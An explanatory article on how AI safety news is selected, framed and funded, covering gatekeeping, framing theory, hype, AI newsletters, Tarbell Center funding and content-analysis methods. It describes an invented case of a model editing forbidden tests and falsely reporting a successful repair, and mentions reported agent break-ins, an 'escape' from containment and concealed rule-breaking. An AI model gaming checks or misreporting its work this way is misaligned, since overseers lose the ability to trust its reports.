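# How AI Safety News Is Reported and Framed for General Audiences

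## What an AI safety story is, and the terms for studying news

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from AI systems, including harm from systems that act against their developers' intentions. Academics, government institutes and the laboratories that build the systems do this work, and most of what they publish is technical and has few readers. The public learns about the subject from the news, in separate stories about a chatbot that misbehaved in a test, a break-in, a resignation or a bill. For more than seventy years, journalism scholars have studied how events become news stories and how those stories affect readers. They developed their terms by studying foreign crises, election campaigns and wire service reports, and the terms also apply to AI news with a few additions.

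Five types of AI safety story recur. The first reports a laboratory test and usually starts from a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model to report its tests. The harm in these tests is staged, often to see what the model will do. The second type reports an incident, in which harm actually happened, such as the July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The third reports misuse, in which a person uses AI to do wrong, as when a company announces that it has banned accounts run by propagandists. The fourth reports a warning, often about existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent collapse of human control. Many warnings appeared in September 2026. The fifth covers action by politicians, such as a bill or hearing.

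Readers easily confuse test results with incidents, because a test result retold without its setting sounds like an incident. Some events are both, such as the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside an evaluation. Misuse also differs from misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. A model that writes a fake news article on request is an example of misuse, because it is doing what its user wants.

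Most stories develop in a similar way. Somebody publishes a first document, such as a system card, an evaluator's report, the text of a bill or a resignation letter. A reporter on the technology beat, or at a wire agency that sells its copy to many outlets, turns it into several hundred words, usually after calling the developer and one or two outside experts. An editor at each subscribing outlet decides whether to run the piece, trims it and writes a headline. Newsletter writers and digests (publications, written by people or by AI, that summarise the work of others) shorten it further to a paragraph or a line. Columnists, podcasters and legislators then respond to whichever version they saw. The order varies. A specialist newsletter writer may read the system card before any newspaper reporter does, and a senator's remark about a week-old headline can become the first document of a new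 story.

### Gates and news values

Gatekeeping is the process of deciding which events become news. The term comes from the social psychologist Kurt Lewin, and the classic newsroom study is *The "Gatekeeper"* (White, 1964), first published in 1950. White persuaded the wire editor of a Midwestern morning newspaper to keep every dispatch he rejected during one week of February 1949 and write his reason on it. The editor, whom White called "Mr. Gates", received about 12,000 column inches from three agencies and printed 1,297. Some of his reasons were openly personal ("Don't care for suicides"). But 423 of his notes rejected the item itself, and 910 mostly cited space, timing or a better version from another agency. A story that would have made the front page at 7:30 could be rejected at 11 because the page was full.

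Mr. Gates also disliked copy with many figures and chose the easier, more interpretative version when the agencies gave him a choice. That habit would damage an AI safety story, where the figures (how many runs, under what instructions) are often the whole finding. But he printed 63 of the 205 inches of science news he received, a larger share than in any other category. He was only one editor, observed for one week, so neither habit is strong evidence about editors in general.

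News values are the traits of an event that make it likely to pass the gates. *The Structure of Foreign News* (Galtung and Ruge, 1965) lists twelve. Eight come from an analogy with a listener turning a radio dial: an event has a better chance if it fits the rhythm of publication, is big, is unambiguous, is meaningful to the audience, matches what people expect, is nonetheless surprising, is already in the news, or balances the rest of the page. The other four, which Galtung and Ruge thought more particular to Western culture, are elite nations, elite people, events attributable to specific individuals, and bad news. They did not base the list on observations of journalists at work, and *What Is News?* (Harcup and O'Neill, 2001), which revisited the factors, pointed out that they never claimed it was complete.

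Even so, the list fits AI safety rather well. Rhythm is the clearest example. Galtung and Ruge remarked that the building of a dam goes unnoticed but its inauguration does not. Similarly, a researcher's resignation happens on a single day, while two years of slow improvement in methods for monitoring models offers no single event to report. Expectation and surprise are compatible criteria, since Galtung and Ruge meant that the best candidate for news is an unexpected event within a familiar pattern. A machine that disobeys meets both, because it is rare in life but familiar from films.

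Their idea of "personification" needs some stretching to cover AI models. They argued that news tends to present events as sentences with a named person or small group as the subject, because a person acts within a news cycle and one interview is enough for a story, whereas an account of structures takes many. An AI model is an odd but convenient subject for such a sentence, because it has a name, produces quotable text, and does things on a particular day. The training process and commercial deadline behind it are much harder to portray this way.

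Galtung and Ruge counted some seven or eight steps between a foreign event and the printed page, with selection and distortion possible at each. They expected more selection and distortion at newspapers that want mass circulation, because everyone in the chain tries to guess what the next person will want.

### How much coverage, and what kind

Agenda-setting is the influence that the amount of news coverage has on which issues people think are important. The political scientist Bernard Cohen described the idea in 1963, when he wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". McCombs and Shaw tried to measure this influence in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues of the 1968 presidential campaign, then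 sorted both the answers and the political content of nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts into the same categories. The correlation between the media's emphasis on the main issues and the voters' emphasis on them was +0.967.

That number is startling, but it comes from a few issues (the tables list five) and from group averages. McCombs and Shaw wrote that the correlation did not prove agenda-setting. They could argue that Chapel Hill voters had hardly set the national media's agenda, but voters and journalists may both have been following the candidates. A decade later, researchers still disagreed about whether the media's agenda shaped the public's or the reverse, and *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* makes the case for settling the question by experiment.

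Agenda-setting concerns how much coverage a subject gets. Ten front-page articles presenting AI as a threat to humanity and ten calling that threat a marketing stunt would raise the subject about equally on the public's list of important issues, though the two sets differ in framing.

A media storm is a sudden rise in coverage of one subject, which then takes up a large share of the news for days or weeks. UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?*, on research by the political scientist Amber Boydstun and co-authors, sets the minimum at a week and adds that even people who ignore the news will have heard of the event. *When it Rains, it Pours* (2023) distinguishes media storms from news waves, in which coverage grows out of proportion to the number of events, and from "media hypes", which are news waves where news reports produce more news reports. The term "media storm" doesn't specify what causes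 the rise, but one proposed cause is that once a subject is hot, editors print items about it that they would have rejected a month earlier. A media storm over AI incidents is therefore weak evidence that incidents have become more common.

### Frames

A frame is the choice of what to stress in a story. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gave the definition that most later work starts from. A writer frames a subject by picking out parts of it and making them salient, that is, easier for an audience to notice, find meaning in or remember. A frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though it need not do all four. Entman's example was American foreign news during the cold war, which picked out certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and recommended American support for the other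 side.

Entman retells the standard demonstration that wording alone can matter, an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Subjects chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the safe option was worded "200 people will be saved", 72 percent chose it, compared with 22 percent when the same option was worded "400 people will die".

In an invented case, a laboratory asks a model to repair a broken program and forbids it to edit the tests that check the repair. In 12 of 100 trials the model edits the tests so that the broken program passes, and in 3 of those 12 it writes in its final message that the repair worked. The engineers trace the behaviour to a training rule that rewarded passing tests, change the rule, and reduce the rate to 2 in 100. The company releases the model on schedule and describes all of this in the system card,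 which three reporters read.

| Version | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Firm released AI it knew could cheat" | A coding tool fakes its results | Managers who kept to the release date | The company was reckless | Outside audits, fines |
| "AI defies orders, then lies about it" | Humans are losing control of a machine | The machine's own will | The machine is treacherous | A halt, or none offered |
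| "Engineers fix loophole in coding tool" | A coding tool fakes its results | A badly designed training rule | None | The fix, already made |

The negligence story and the debugging story describe the same problem but give it different causes, which lead to different judgements and remedies. A fine, for example, is a possible remedy when the cause is a company but not when it is a training rule. The rebellion story differs from both in all four functions, including the problem. The debugging story leaves out moral judgement, which is also a choice, and one that suits the company.

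All three reporters could have printed only accurate numbers. The negligence story would lead with the 2 in 100 that remained at release, the rebellion story with the 3 false messages, and the debugging story with the fall from 12 to 2. Adding a sentence with the missing facts at the end would not help much. Entman distinguished between scattering a few opposing facts through a story and making a second interpretation equally salient, and he thought journalists who follow the rules of objectivity often do only the first. He also made clear that a frame in the text does not guarantee an effect on the audience. For example, a programmer who has seen many such loopholes may not be alarmed by the rebellion headline.

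### Hype, criti-hype and human words for machines

Hype is inflated expectation of a technology combined with a rise in attention to it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes how expectations and attention usually climb, often followed by disappointment and occasionally by a breakthrough. Hype attracts investors and governments partly by giving the impression that an opportunity will soon close, which makes them afraid of missing out. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh Business School treat hype as a skill, since firms that master it gain visibility and money while equally inventive firms that do not may go unnoticed. A "media hype" is different. It is a self-feeding burst of news coverage, which can be about a scandal and raise no one's expectations of a technology.

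Criti-hype is criticism that accepts, and so spreads, a company's inflated account of its technology's power. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, made this complaint in an essay on criticism and technology hype. Journalists at Vice applied it to predictions that AI will kill everyone, while admitting that they were often fond of the genre themselves. The charge is strong when a critic's only source for a model's abilities is the company that sells it, and much weaker when an outside evaluator has tested the model. It concerns who gains from a story and leaves open whether the danger is real, since a company can profit from a correct warning.

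Anthropomorphism, describing a machine as if it had human thoughts, feelings or motives, is one way hype enters a story. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) trace much of it to the field's own vocabulary. "Hallucination" is a technical term for false output, but in everyday use it suggests a disturbed mind, and it has led to headlines such as "Anthropic CEO claims AI models hallucinate less than humans". "Alignment" sounds like moral harmony with humanity, but in practice it often means training on a narrow stand-in for people's preferences. They call this pattern "glosslighting", in which speakers get the effect of the familiar meaning and can retreat to the technical one when challenged, whether or not they intend to deceive.

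Their evidence is a close reading of terms, so it does not show how many readers take "hallucinate" literally. In practice, a reporter who avoids every verb of action will also struggle to say what happened, because modern systems run commands, send messages and delete files. "The model edited the tests" describes an event that anyone can check in the logs, whereas "The model wanted to win" adds a motive, which is where the rebellion story above departs from its source.

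### What the different kinds of evidence can show

People who produce news can give reasons for their decisions that an archive of articles does not contain. But their accounts rely on memory and are sometimes self-flattering. Mr. Gates, for example, wrote his notes at one in the morning, after finishing his pages, and gave no reason for rejecting a dispatch if he could not remember it.

In content analysis, people or software label a body of articles by fixed rules and count the results. This can show how much coverage there was, when it rose and which frames were common, but not what readers took from the coverage. Entman also complained that coders often add up positive and negative remarks without giving a headline more weight than a clause in the twentieth paragraph.

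Comparing a report with its source shows what was left out and which claims were stated more strongly. It can show who made those changes only if every intermediate version survives, and a missing caveat may not have misled anyone. Reconstructing a single news cycle shows more of the sequence, including who copied whom, but researchers tend to choose unusually large cycles.

Experiments give the best evidence of cause. Because Kahneman and Tversky changed only the wording, the wording must explain the difference in people's answers. But the setting is artificial, since people read one short text with no rival version beside it and answer at once. Many experiments never test whether the effect lasts until the following week, after people have seen a dozen other headlines.

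Surveys measure what large populations believe, and repeated surveys can track change. On their own they cannot show whether news coverage produced those beliefs, and the wording of a question also frames the issue. Entman cites 1991 work by the political scientist Paul Sniderman and colleagues on attitudes to AIDS. A majority supported the rights of people with the disease when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

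## Who chooses and summarises the stories

Mr. Gates, the newspaper editor White studied, chose stories alone at night from the copy of three wire agencies. An AI safety story now passes through more people, who work for different employers, from a laboratory's press staff to a newsletter writer. Several have explained in interviews, ethics pages and fundraising appeals how they choose stories. They have some interest in looking good, so their accounts are most useful where they admit something awkward or can be checked against grant records.

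### Working to the companies' calendar

A laboratory that releases a model usually publishes the announcement, test scores and system card together. Sometimes its press staff show the material to a few reporters beforehand under an embargo, an agreement to publish nothing before a set hour. This gives those reporters time to read it and call outside experts, but the company chooses who gets early access. Other reporters start reading after the first headlines appear. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic judged too dangerous to release to the public in April 2026, was 244 pages long, according to Transformer, a specialist publication on AI policy. A reporter with a deadline that afternoon will probably read the summary, search the document for a few alarming words and call someone about it.

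Marisa Porto, who holds a chair in local news at the University of North Carolina, said in an interview for Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* that hardly anyone goes back to ask whether an AI product worked, whether people adopted it and what the trade-offs were. She blamed speed and money, saying that newsrooms can't keep up with the releases and that a story even a day late loses much of its value.

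This hurts safety stories more than most product news. In the invented case of the model that edited its tests, a reporter could learn only months later whether the engineers' fix still worked when customers gave the model longer and messier jobs. By then the company would have a newer model, and the technology desk would be writing about that one.

In a 2023 essay, Felix Simon, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, described the resulting pattern as a hype cycle. A new technology prompts wild expectations, the press sorts them into utopian and dystopian stories, and after some months more nuanced coverage appears and attention cools. If he is right, the most careful articles appear when fewer people are looking for them. Simon was writing when ChatGPT was still new. The large developers together now release a model every few weeks, so a new cycle may begin before coverage of the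 last one becomes more careful.

Simon also told Straight Arrow that reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. The media researcher Rasmus Nielsen reached a similar view from older studies in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. In one of those studies, from 2018, nearly 60 percent of British articles on AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement.

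Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, has made nearly the opposite complaint. In *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism* (2025), he told Daniel Filan that most journalists did not believe AI that could do almost everything a human can was possible, let alone close, and that many saw talk of it as marketing. He thought the industry's record of false promises justified much of this scepticism, but feared that reporters who would not consider the claims even as hypotheticals might fail to keep up with events. Filan noted that magazines ran sympathetic profiles of people who expected an AI catastrophe, but he doubted that any newspaper had run a column on which presidential candidate would be better at preventing one. (Such a column appeared a few days after the recording.) Hashim's explanation was that journalists found the belief interesting but did not share it.

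Simon and Hashim can both be right. A reporter may too readily believe claims about what a product does today, yet doubt what its makers expect in three years. Press staff can supply a demonstration and figures for today's product, but only a forecast for a future one.

Charlie Warzel, a staff writer at The Atlantic, disagrees with Hashim more directly. He told Straight Arrow that a healthy press should focus on what is possible now and leave out future hypotheticals. That rule would protect readers from a lot of salesmanship, but it would also exclude most warnings about existential risk, which concern systems that nobody has built yet. It also works only if reporters notice promptly when something hypothetical becomes real.

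Warzel also described how reporters come to write the same story. When a subject fills a reporter's feed on X, the whole world seems to be discussing it, so many reporters cover it. Each person in Galtung and Ruge's chain had to guess what the next one would want, but on X they can all see one another's guesses. Porto added that companies such as Google and Meta influence what the public talks about because they control what their sites show.

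Hashim attributed the thin coverage mainly to journalism's poor finances. AI reporters told him that they wanted to cover far more than they had time for. His employer, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, is a nonprofit that pays for reporting on AI. Its staff wrote in a 2025 fundraising appeal, Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, that even a technology desk deeply engaged with AI will tend to put model releases and funding deals ahead of longer-term trends, and that coverage of technical findings and Chinese policy suffers most. The staff had a reason to call the shortage severe because they were raising money to fix it, but Porto, who was not raising money, described much the same shortage.

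### Seven newsletters and digests

Newsletters fill some of the gap. Their writers are gatekeepers too, but they have fewer constraints than Mr. Gates had because they have no fixed page space and often no editor who can overrule them. English-language publications that regularly cover AI safety include *Transformer*, *Import AI*, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Don't Worry About the Vase*, *AI as Normal Technology*, *Understanding AI* and *The Rundown AI*.

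| Publication | Who writes it | Main income or tie | Usual form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Editors and reporters in a unit of the Tarbell Center | Philanthropy, mostly from Coefficient Giving | Weekly briefing of short items, plus features and opinion |
| Import AI | Jack Clark | Clark co-founded Anthropic | Summaries of research papers, with notes on why they matter |
| AI Safety Newsletter | Staff of the Center for AI Safety | A nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk | A few developments per issue, explained for lay readers |
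| Don't Worry About the Vase | Zvi Mowshowitz | Independent writer | Very long weekly posts of quotation and reply |
| AI as Normal Technology | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Academic computer scientists | Essays at irregular intervals |
| Understanding AI | Timothy B. Lee and Kai Williams | Paid subscriptions | Reported explainers |
| The Rundown AI | Staff of a newsletter company | Advertising | Daily email of brief items and tips on tools |

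A newsletter's format affects which stories it includes. The Rundown AI has room for a handful of items a day, and many of its readers want to use AI tools, so safety findings compete with product launches for space. Clark starts from research papers, so he can include alignment results that newspapers wouldn't print. Mowshowitz leaves out the least. He quotes developers, critics and strangers on X at length and responds to them, so readers can check his interpretation against the quoted passages, though this can take an hour.

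Narayanan and Kapoor publish when they have an argument to make. Their central argument is that AI will spread through society at roughly the pace of earlier general technologies such as electricity. On that view, many stories that the Center for AI Safety's staff would treat as urgent look minor. The center organised the 2023 statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. One newsletter could therefore present a test result as an early warning while the other presented it as an engineering problem, even if everything in both was true.

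Transformer has published the most about its own methods. Hashim started it as a mostly one-person weekly. He told Filan that media organisations' newsletters mainly promoted their own articles and that other newsletters covered only deals or only policy, so he wanted a digest as comprehensive and quick to read as possible. Most items got about a sentence with a link, and bigger stories got a little more. He also wanted to publicise arguments that people in the field made in conversation but had never written up simply, such as the case for regulating models by the amount of computing used to train them.

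In his launch post, Transformer's editor called the publication "unashamedly opinionated", like The Economist, where he used to work, and wrote that AI needs regulation. He had also been head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to Transformer's staff page. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard AI as a leading danger to humanity.) In Transformer's relaunch post in September 2025, he announced a larger team, including a managing editor and a reporter in the San Francisco area, and a section for outside opinion pieces.

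The editors now describe their position more cautiously. In Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, they see a "non-negligible chance" of AI that radically reshapes society, and a chance that it poses society-wide risks. Beyond that, they claim deep uncertainty and promise a range of opinions. Most newspapers also have a view, at least implicitly, but readers can discount for Transformer's more easily because the editors have written it down. The view still affects which stories they choose, because an editor who takes catastrophe seriously will see news in a test result that another would pass over.

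Transformer's front page in spring 2026 shows the mixture. The March 13 briefing carried the headline "The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion", about AI speeding up AI research. Below it, the editors advertised stories on Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon, Senator Ted Cruz's preparations for AI legislation, and a delay to Meta's next model. The first two concern the government, as expected from a publication that wants decision-makers to read it. The headline was about a forecast, the kind of subject Warzel wants reporters to leave alone.

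A later issue of Transformer, *A secret AI framework won't work*, has a section of quotations called "The Discourse". It quotes Senator Chris Murphy, who said an OpenAI model's "escape" from containment "should scare the hell out of everyone", and a congressman who wants to ban superintelligence. It also quotes the Washington Post's editorial writers, who objected to the word "escape". Their objection appeared beside quotations from two alarmed legislators and a link to Hashim's own call to solve alignment before training more powerful systems. Entman would probably have classed the objection as an opposing fact rather than an equally salient second interpretation.

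Transformer ran its article on Mythos Preview under the headline "Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules — and tries to hide it". The article itself was more careful, reporting Anthropic's judgement that the model was its best-aligned so far and explaining that the evidence of concealment came partly from a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. The word "knows" reduces this to a claim about a mind, even though Transformer is a specialist publication and its reporter had plainly dealt with the technical material.

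A publication with a philanthropic funder still faces pressure to attract readers. In April 2026 Hashim advertised for a head of audience who would run paid LinkedIn campaigns and work with reporters and editors on "headlines, framing, and packaging".

### Who reads them

No newsletter on the list publishes the names of its subscribers, so information about their readers comes from the publishers. Hashim told Filan that many people in the AI field, many journalists and "quite a lot of policymakers" read Transformer. In its 2025 appeal, the Tarbell Center reported that Transformer had more than 6,000 subscribers and set a goal of 40,000. By April 2026 it had over 11,000, with particular growth in Washington, and the editors were aiming for 20,000 by the end of the year. The total is believable, because a publisher would be unlikely to invent a figure so far below its own target. The growth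 in Washington is harder to interpret, because the new readers there could be lobbyists, reporters, think-tank staff or officials.

Transformer's eleven thousand subscribers are few compared with those of The Rundown AI, whose publisher claims more than a million. But if Transformer's list includes committee staff who draft bills, its influence on policy might well be greater. The journalists on the list are a second route to influence, since a reporter who first learns of a system card from a one-sentence item in a digest first sees what someone else thought mattered in it. The Tarbell Center told donors that the New York Times, Politico and the Financial Times had cited Transformer. In a comment on the appeal, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs a French AI safety organisation, called the newsletter "critical epistemic infrastructure". Because he works in the field, his praise is better evidence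 that AI safety researchers read the newsletter than that anyone else does.

Commercial publishers also see a market among policy readers. In February, *Washington Post Intelligence hires Guggenheim to write AI/tech policy newsletter* (Roush, 2026) reported that the Post's intelligence service had hired Benjamin Guggenheim, who covered Congress for Politico.

### Philanthropy and the charge of bias

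The Tarbell Center, founded in 2022, runs a fellowship that places reporters in other organisations' newsrooms. Fellows take a three-month course on AI and journalism, then work for nine months at a host outlet. Hosts have included Time, CBS News and MIT Technology Review. The center's *Fellowship* page lists salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, with more for senior fellows. The center also gives grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for individual reporting projects. In October 2026 it announced a fund that will give newsrooms at least $10 million by the end of 2027, as Max Tani reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (2026). The first grants were $250,000 for an investigative team at the American public radio network NPR and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a show by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, according to Chris Roush in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in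 grants for AI journalism* (2026).

Nearly all the money comes from two sources. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, the center's entry in Trace, a public database of AI safety grants, lists about $26.0 million from 11 funders. Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, gave 89 percent of that, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave 8 percent. Coefficient Giving distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first funding round. So about 97 percent of the recorded money comes from people who worry about AI risk and have also invested in Anthropic, a company Tarbell's reporters cover.

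In 2025, OpenAI complained privately about who had paid the reporter of an NBC News story, but did not object to the reporting itself, according to Max Tani's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (2025). NBC had reported that OpenAI was sending legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and one of those nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute, had given money to Tarbell. After the complaint, NBC added a disclosure to the article. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, answered that a "strict firewall" separated funders from fellows, that Tarbell never directs assignments or angles, and that OpenAI was attacking the reporting instead of answering its findings. The institute accounts for less than 1 percent of Tarbell's recorded income, but readers needed to know about the funding, and they learned of it only because OpenAI complained.

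*Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, published by the conservative Washington Examiner, reviewed the work of the 2025 fellows and found that safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics and that many angles were popular with effective altruists. Some of its examples support its thesis better than others. Models that mislead their users are a classic concern of effective altruists, but the list also includes bigotry in AI models, cheating with AI and the energy use of data centers, which critics who consider talk of extinction a distraction are at least as likely to raise. The Examiner conceded that fellows had written some positive pieces and that negative headlines attract more readers, which would push any reporter on the beat toward negative stories.

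In November 2026 Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money* (2026), an article on a partisan site, repeated the charge in a stronger form, drawing on the researcher Kevin Bass. It concerns the scandal in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 and came back eleven days later. Hashim had published "Jensen Huang should resign" three days before the resignation, *Machine Gods* gave five of its first 11 episodes to the story, and Bass counted 20 pieces on it by present and past Tarbell fellows. The alleged motive is that Moskovitz's foundation gains when Anthropic does, and Huang had publicly feuded with Anthropic's chief executive. But Freedom Bunker concedes that no grant record links money to any article or episode, and that the New York Times broke the story. Moskovitz has also urged Anthropic and its rivals to slow down.

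Neither the Examiner nor Freedom Bunker compared the fellows with other reporters. Twenty pieces about the head of the leading AI chipmaker is a lot only if the fellows' colleagues on the same desks wrote far fewer that month. A fair test would take articles by fellows and by other reporters at the same outlets in the same weeks, hide the bylines, and have coders label each article's topic and frame. If fellows chose the rebellion frame twice as often as their colleagues, that would give the charge some support.

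The Canadian writer Stephen Downes objected that Tarbell exerts its influence when it selects the fellows, and the firewall does not address this. Tarbell's website says it judges applicants on journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment", as the Washington Examiner noted. However, its 2025 appeal listed journalists' scepticism about transformative AI among the reasons newsrooms would fail to cover AI properly, and attributed this scepticism largely to a lack of engagement with the evidence. Selectors who believe that could easily score a well-read sceptic low on understanding without meaning to. But if the sceptics have not read the evidence, teaching it to reporters is a service, and Tarbell's donors would say that this is all they are paying for.

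Part of the effect on coverage is deliberate and public. The same appeal set goals of supporting 10,000 stories by 2030 and having AI reported with at least the urgency of climate change. Blessing Otoibhi's *Tarbell Center opens applications for journalism grants on AI reporting* lists Tarbell's six preferred areas for its 2026 reporting grants, including accountability reporting on frontier companies, military use and developments in China. Paying for more stories on chosen subjects affects the news agenda whatever each story concludes. The firewall doesn't prevent this, because it protects the angle of a story and has no effect on the number of stories.

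The strongest praise for the fellows' work comes from Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. He wrote on the fundraising page that Tarbell journalists who contacted him had read the paper, asked critical questions and made far fewer factual errors than the average reporter he dealt with. He was comparing from memory while recommending a $10,000 donation. Mowshowitz was less enthusiastic when he reviewed the center for donors in November 2025. He doubted that the field needed more investment of this kind, since he never ran short of technology reporting to write about, though he thought the sums per person were small and useful.

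Philanthropic money sometimes supports a reporter until the outlet takes over the salary. Tarbell supported Kai Williams's reporting for Understanding AI until Lee put him on the payroll. In *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom*, Lee told paying readers that their subscriptions now covered Williams's salary. By Tarbell's count, 42 percent of its full-time fellowship alumni had journalism jobs at leading outlets by 2025.

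Tani concluded in Semafor that fellows had produced real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic, but that editors should hesitate to host reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view on the subject. Semafor had itself briefly hosted a fellow. A leading thinker on the ethics of nonprofit media declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

### Money from the companies, and writers with a stake

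AI companies pay news organisations too. Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025) counted 19 publishers and organisations with ties to OpenAI by that January, including the Associated Press and Le Monde. Romy Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI added $10 million, half in cash and half in credits for its products, to a fellowship programme at the Lenfest Institute, which supports local news. Tarbell's new fund, which followed within a week, is the same size. The same month, OpenAI (2026) announced a collaboration with two American journalism schools.

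Most of this money pays for archives and for newsrooms' use of AI, not for articles about AI safety. Critics worry that newsrooms will come to depend on it. The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds journalism, has described how earlier funding from technology companies went mostly to regions where those companies faced the heaviest regulatory pressure. An outlet whose local bureaus depend on OpenAI has a reason to cover the company gently, and that reason can still matter even if no individual reporter feels it. Axios is the obvious example. Its chief executive, Jim VandeHei, had complained of a "welfare-state mentality" among companies begging OpenAI and Google for money, and then accepted OpenAI's support for four newsrooms. In August 2026 he told the Columbia Journalism Review that if a payment feels fair, "you say yes".

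The safeguard is again disclosure. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) stated that Axios and OpenAI had a licensing agreement and that Axios kept its editorial independence. It also mentioned the copyright suits that the New York Times and eight other newspapers have brought against OpenAI. Those papers have an opposing financial interest. Comparing an outlet's articles on OpenAI from the year before a deal or lawsuit with those from the year after would give some idea of whether such interests affect its coverage.

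Some of the closest ties are those of individual writers. Newton has disclosed since 2025 that his partner works at Anthropic, and he mentions it on air. Transformer has stricter rules: a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company, and staff may not own shares in companies they cover. Its rule on funders is narrower, since the editors promise a note only when a story reports on a funder or quotes someone who works for one. The post calling for Huang's resignation didn't need a note, because Nvidia is not a funder, but readers might have wanted to know that the main funder's money had gone into a company whose chief executive was feuding with Huang.

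Transformer's rules would bar Clark from writing about Anthropic. His position at Anthropic is so well known that Import AI's readers can allow for it, and it gives him an understanding of the research that few reporters have. But he still decides which laboratories' papers to cover in each issue, and it would not be hard to count how often he picks Anthropic's over its rivals'.

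## What counts of published articles show

Communication researchers have been counting AI articles for about a decade, under stricter rules than the Washington Examiner and Freedom Bunker applied to Tarbell's fellows. Their results still seem to conflict. Some studies describe the press as repeating what companies tell it, others describe it as spreading alarm, and one found that three newspapers mostly did neither. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the teams counted.

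### How a content analysis works

A content analysis starts with a rule for what counts as an AI article. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, took articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal that a news database listed under artificial intelligence, and kept those that discussed AI in the title or first paragraph. This left 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022. A looser rule includes many more. García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, collected all 2,705 texts that contained the Spanish acronym for AI in six Spanish news outlets over twelve months. Some of these are presumably about something else and mention AI only once.

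Vicsek and colleagues coded articles on 40 variables, including whether an article mentioned benefits or costs of AI, which of the two dominated, and whom the reporter quoted. They counted a benefit whether the article presented it as certain or only possible, but not if the article called it unlikely. "AI may find new antibiotics" and "AI has found a new antibiotic" therefore got the same code.

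If coders don't agree with one another, the count depends on who did the reading. Raw agreement is a poor test when a label is rare, because coders would agree about most articles by chance. Suppose two people read the same 100 articles and each marks seven as mentioning existential risk, but they have only four of those articles in common. They agree about 94 articles and disagree about six. If each had placed seven marks at random, they would have disagreed about only 13 on average. Krippendorff's alpha, the usual measure, corrects for this. It equals one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, here 1 − 6/13, or about 0.54. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers generally want at least 0.80, and the three graduate students who coded the American dailies mostly exceeded it.

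Larger projects give the rules to a language model and check a sample of its labels against human ones. Recall is the share of true cases that the model finds, precision is the share of its labels that are right, and F1 combines the two on a scale from 0 to 1. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise the harms reported in news articles from 27 countries and sort the summaries into categories. On a sample of 1,060 summaries, two of the researchers agreed almost perfectly (alpha 0.97), but the model's F1 against their labels was only 0.60. The researchers kept six categories in which recall was at least 0.7, although precision in some categories was only in the low to mid 0.60s.

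A count can be nearly right despite errors of that size. If 100 articles belong to a category, a model with a recall of 0.7 finds 70 of them. At a precision of 0.65, those 70 are 65 percent of the articles it labels, so it labels about 108, 38 of them wrongly. Comparisons between countries, or between left and right, are riskier because the wrong labels may be concentrated in one group. The same three researchers got better results with a different set of categories in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a study of six countries, where the model reached an F1 of 0.90 on 300 summaries.

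### Before ChatGPT

AI received little news coverage until the mid-2010s. Vicsek and colleagues tracked three daily newspapers from 2010 to 2024. The number of articles about AI in these newspapers began to rise around 2016, peaked in 2019, fell, and then rose sharply in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022.

The tone was favourable for most of the years before that release. Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors reviewed 30 published studies and, as Nielsen reports, found a strong increase in coverage together with "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". In the 2018 British count led by J. Scott Brennen, most articles were tied to industry products or announcements, and a third of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia. Researchers in Canada found that reporters treated AI more as business news than as science and included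 very few critical voices.

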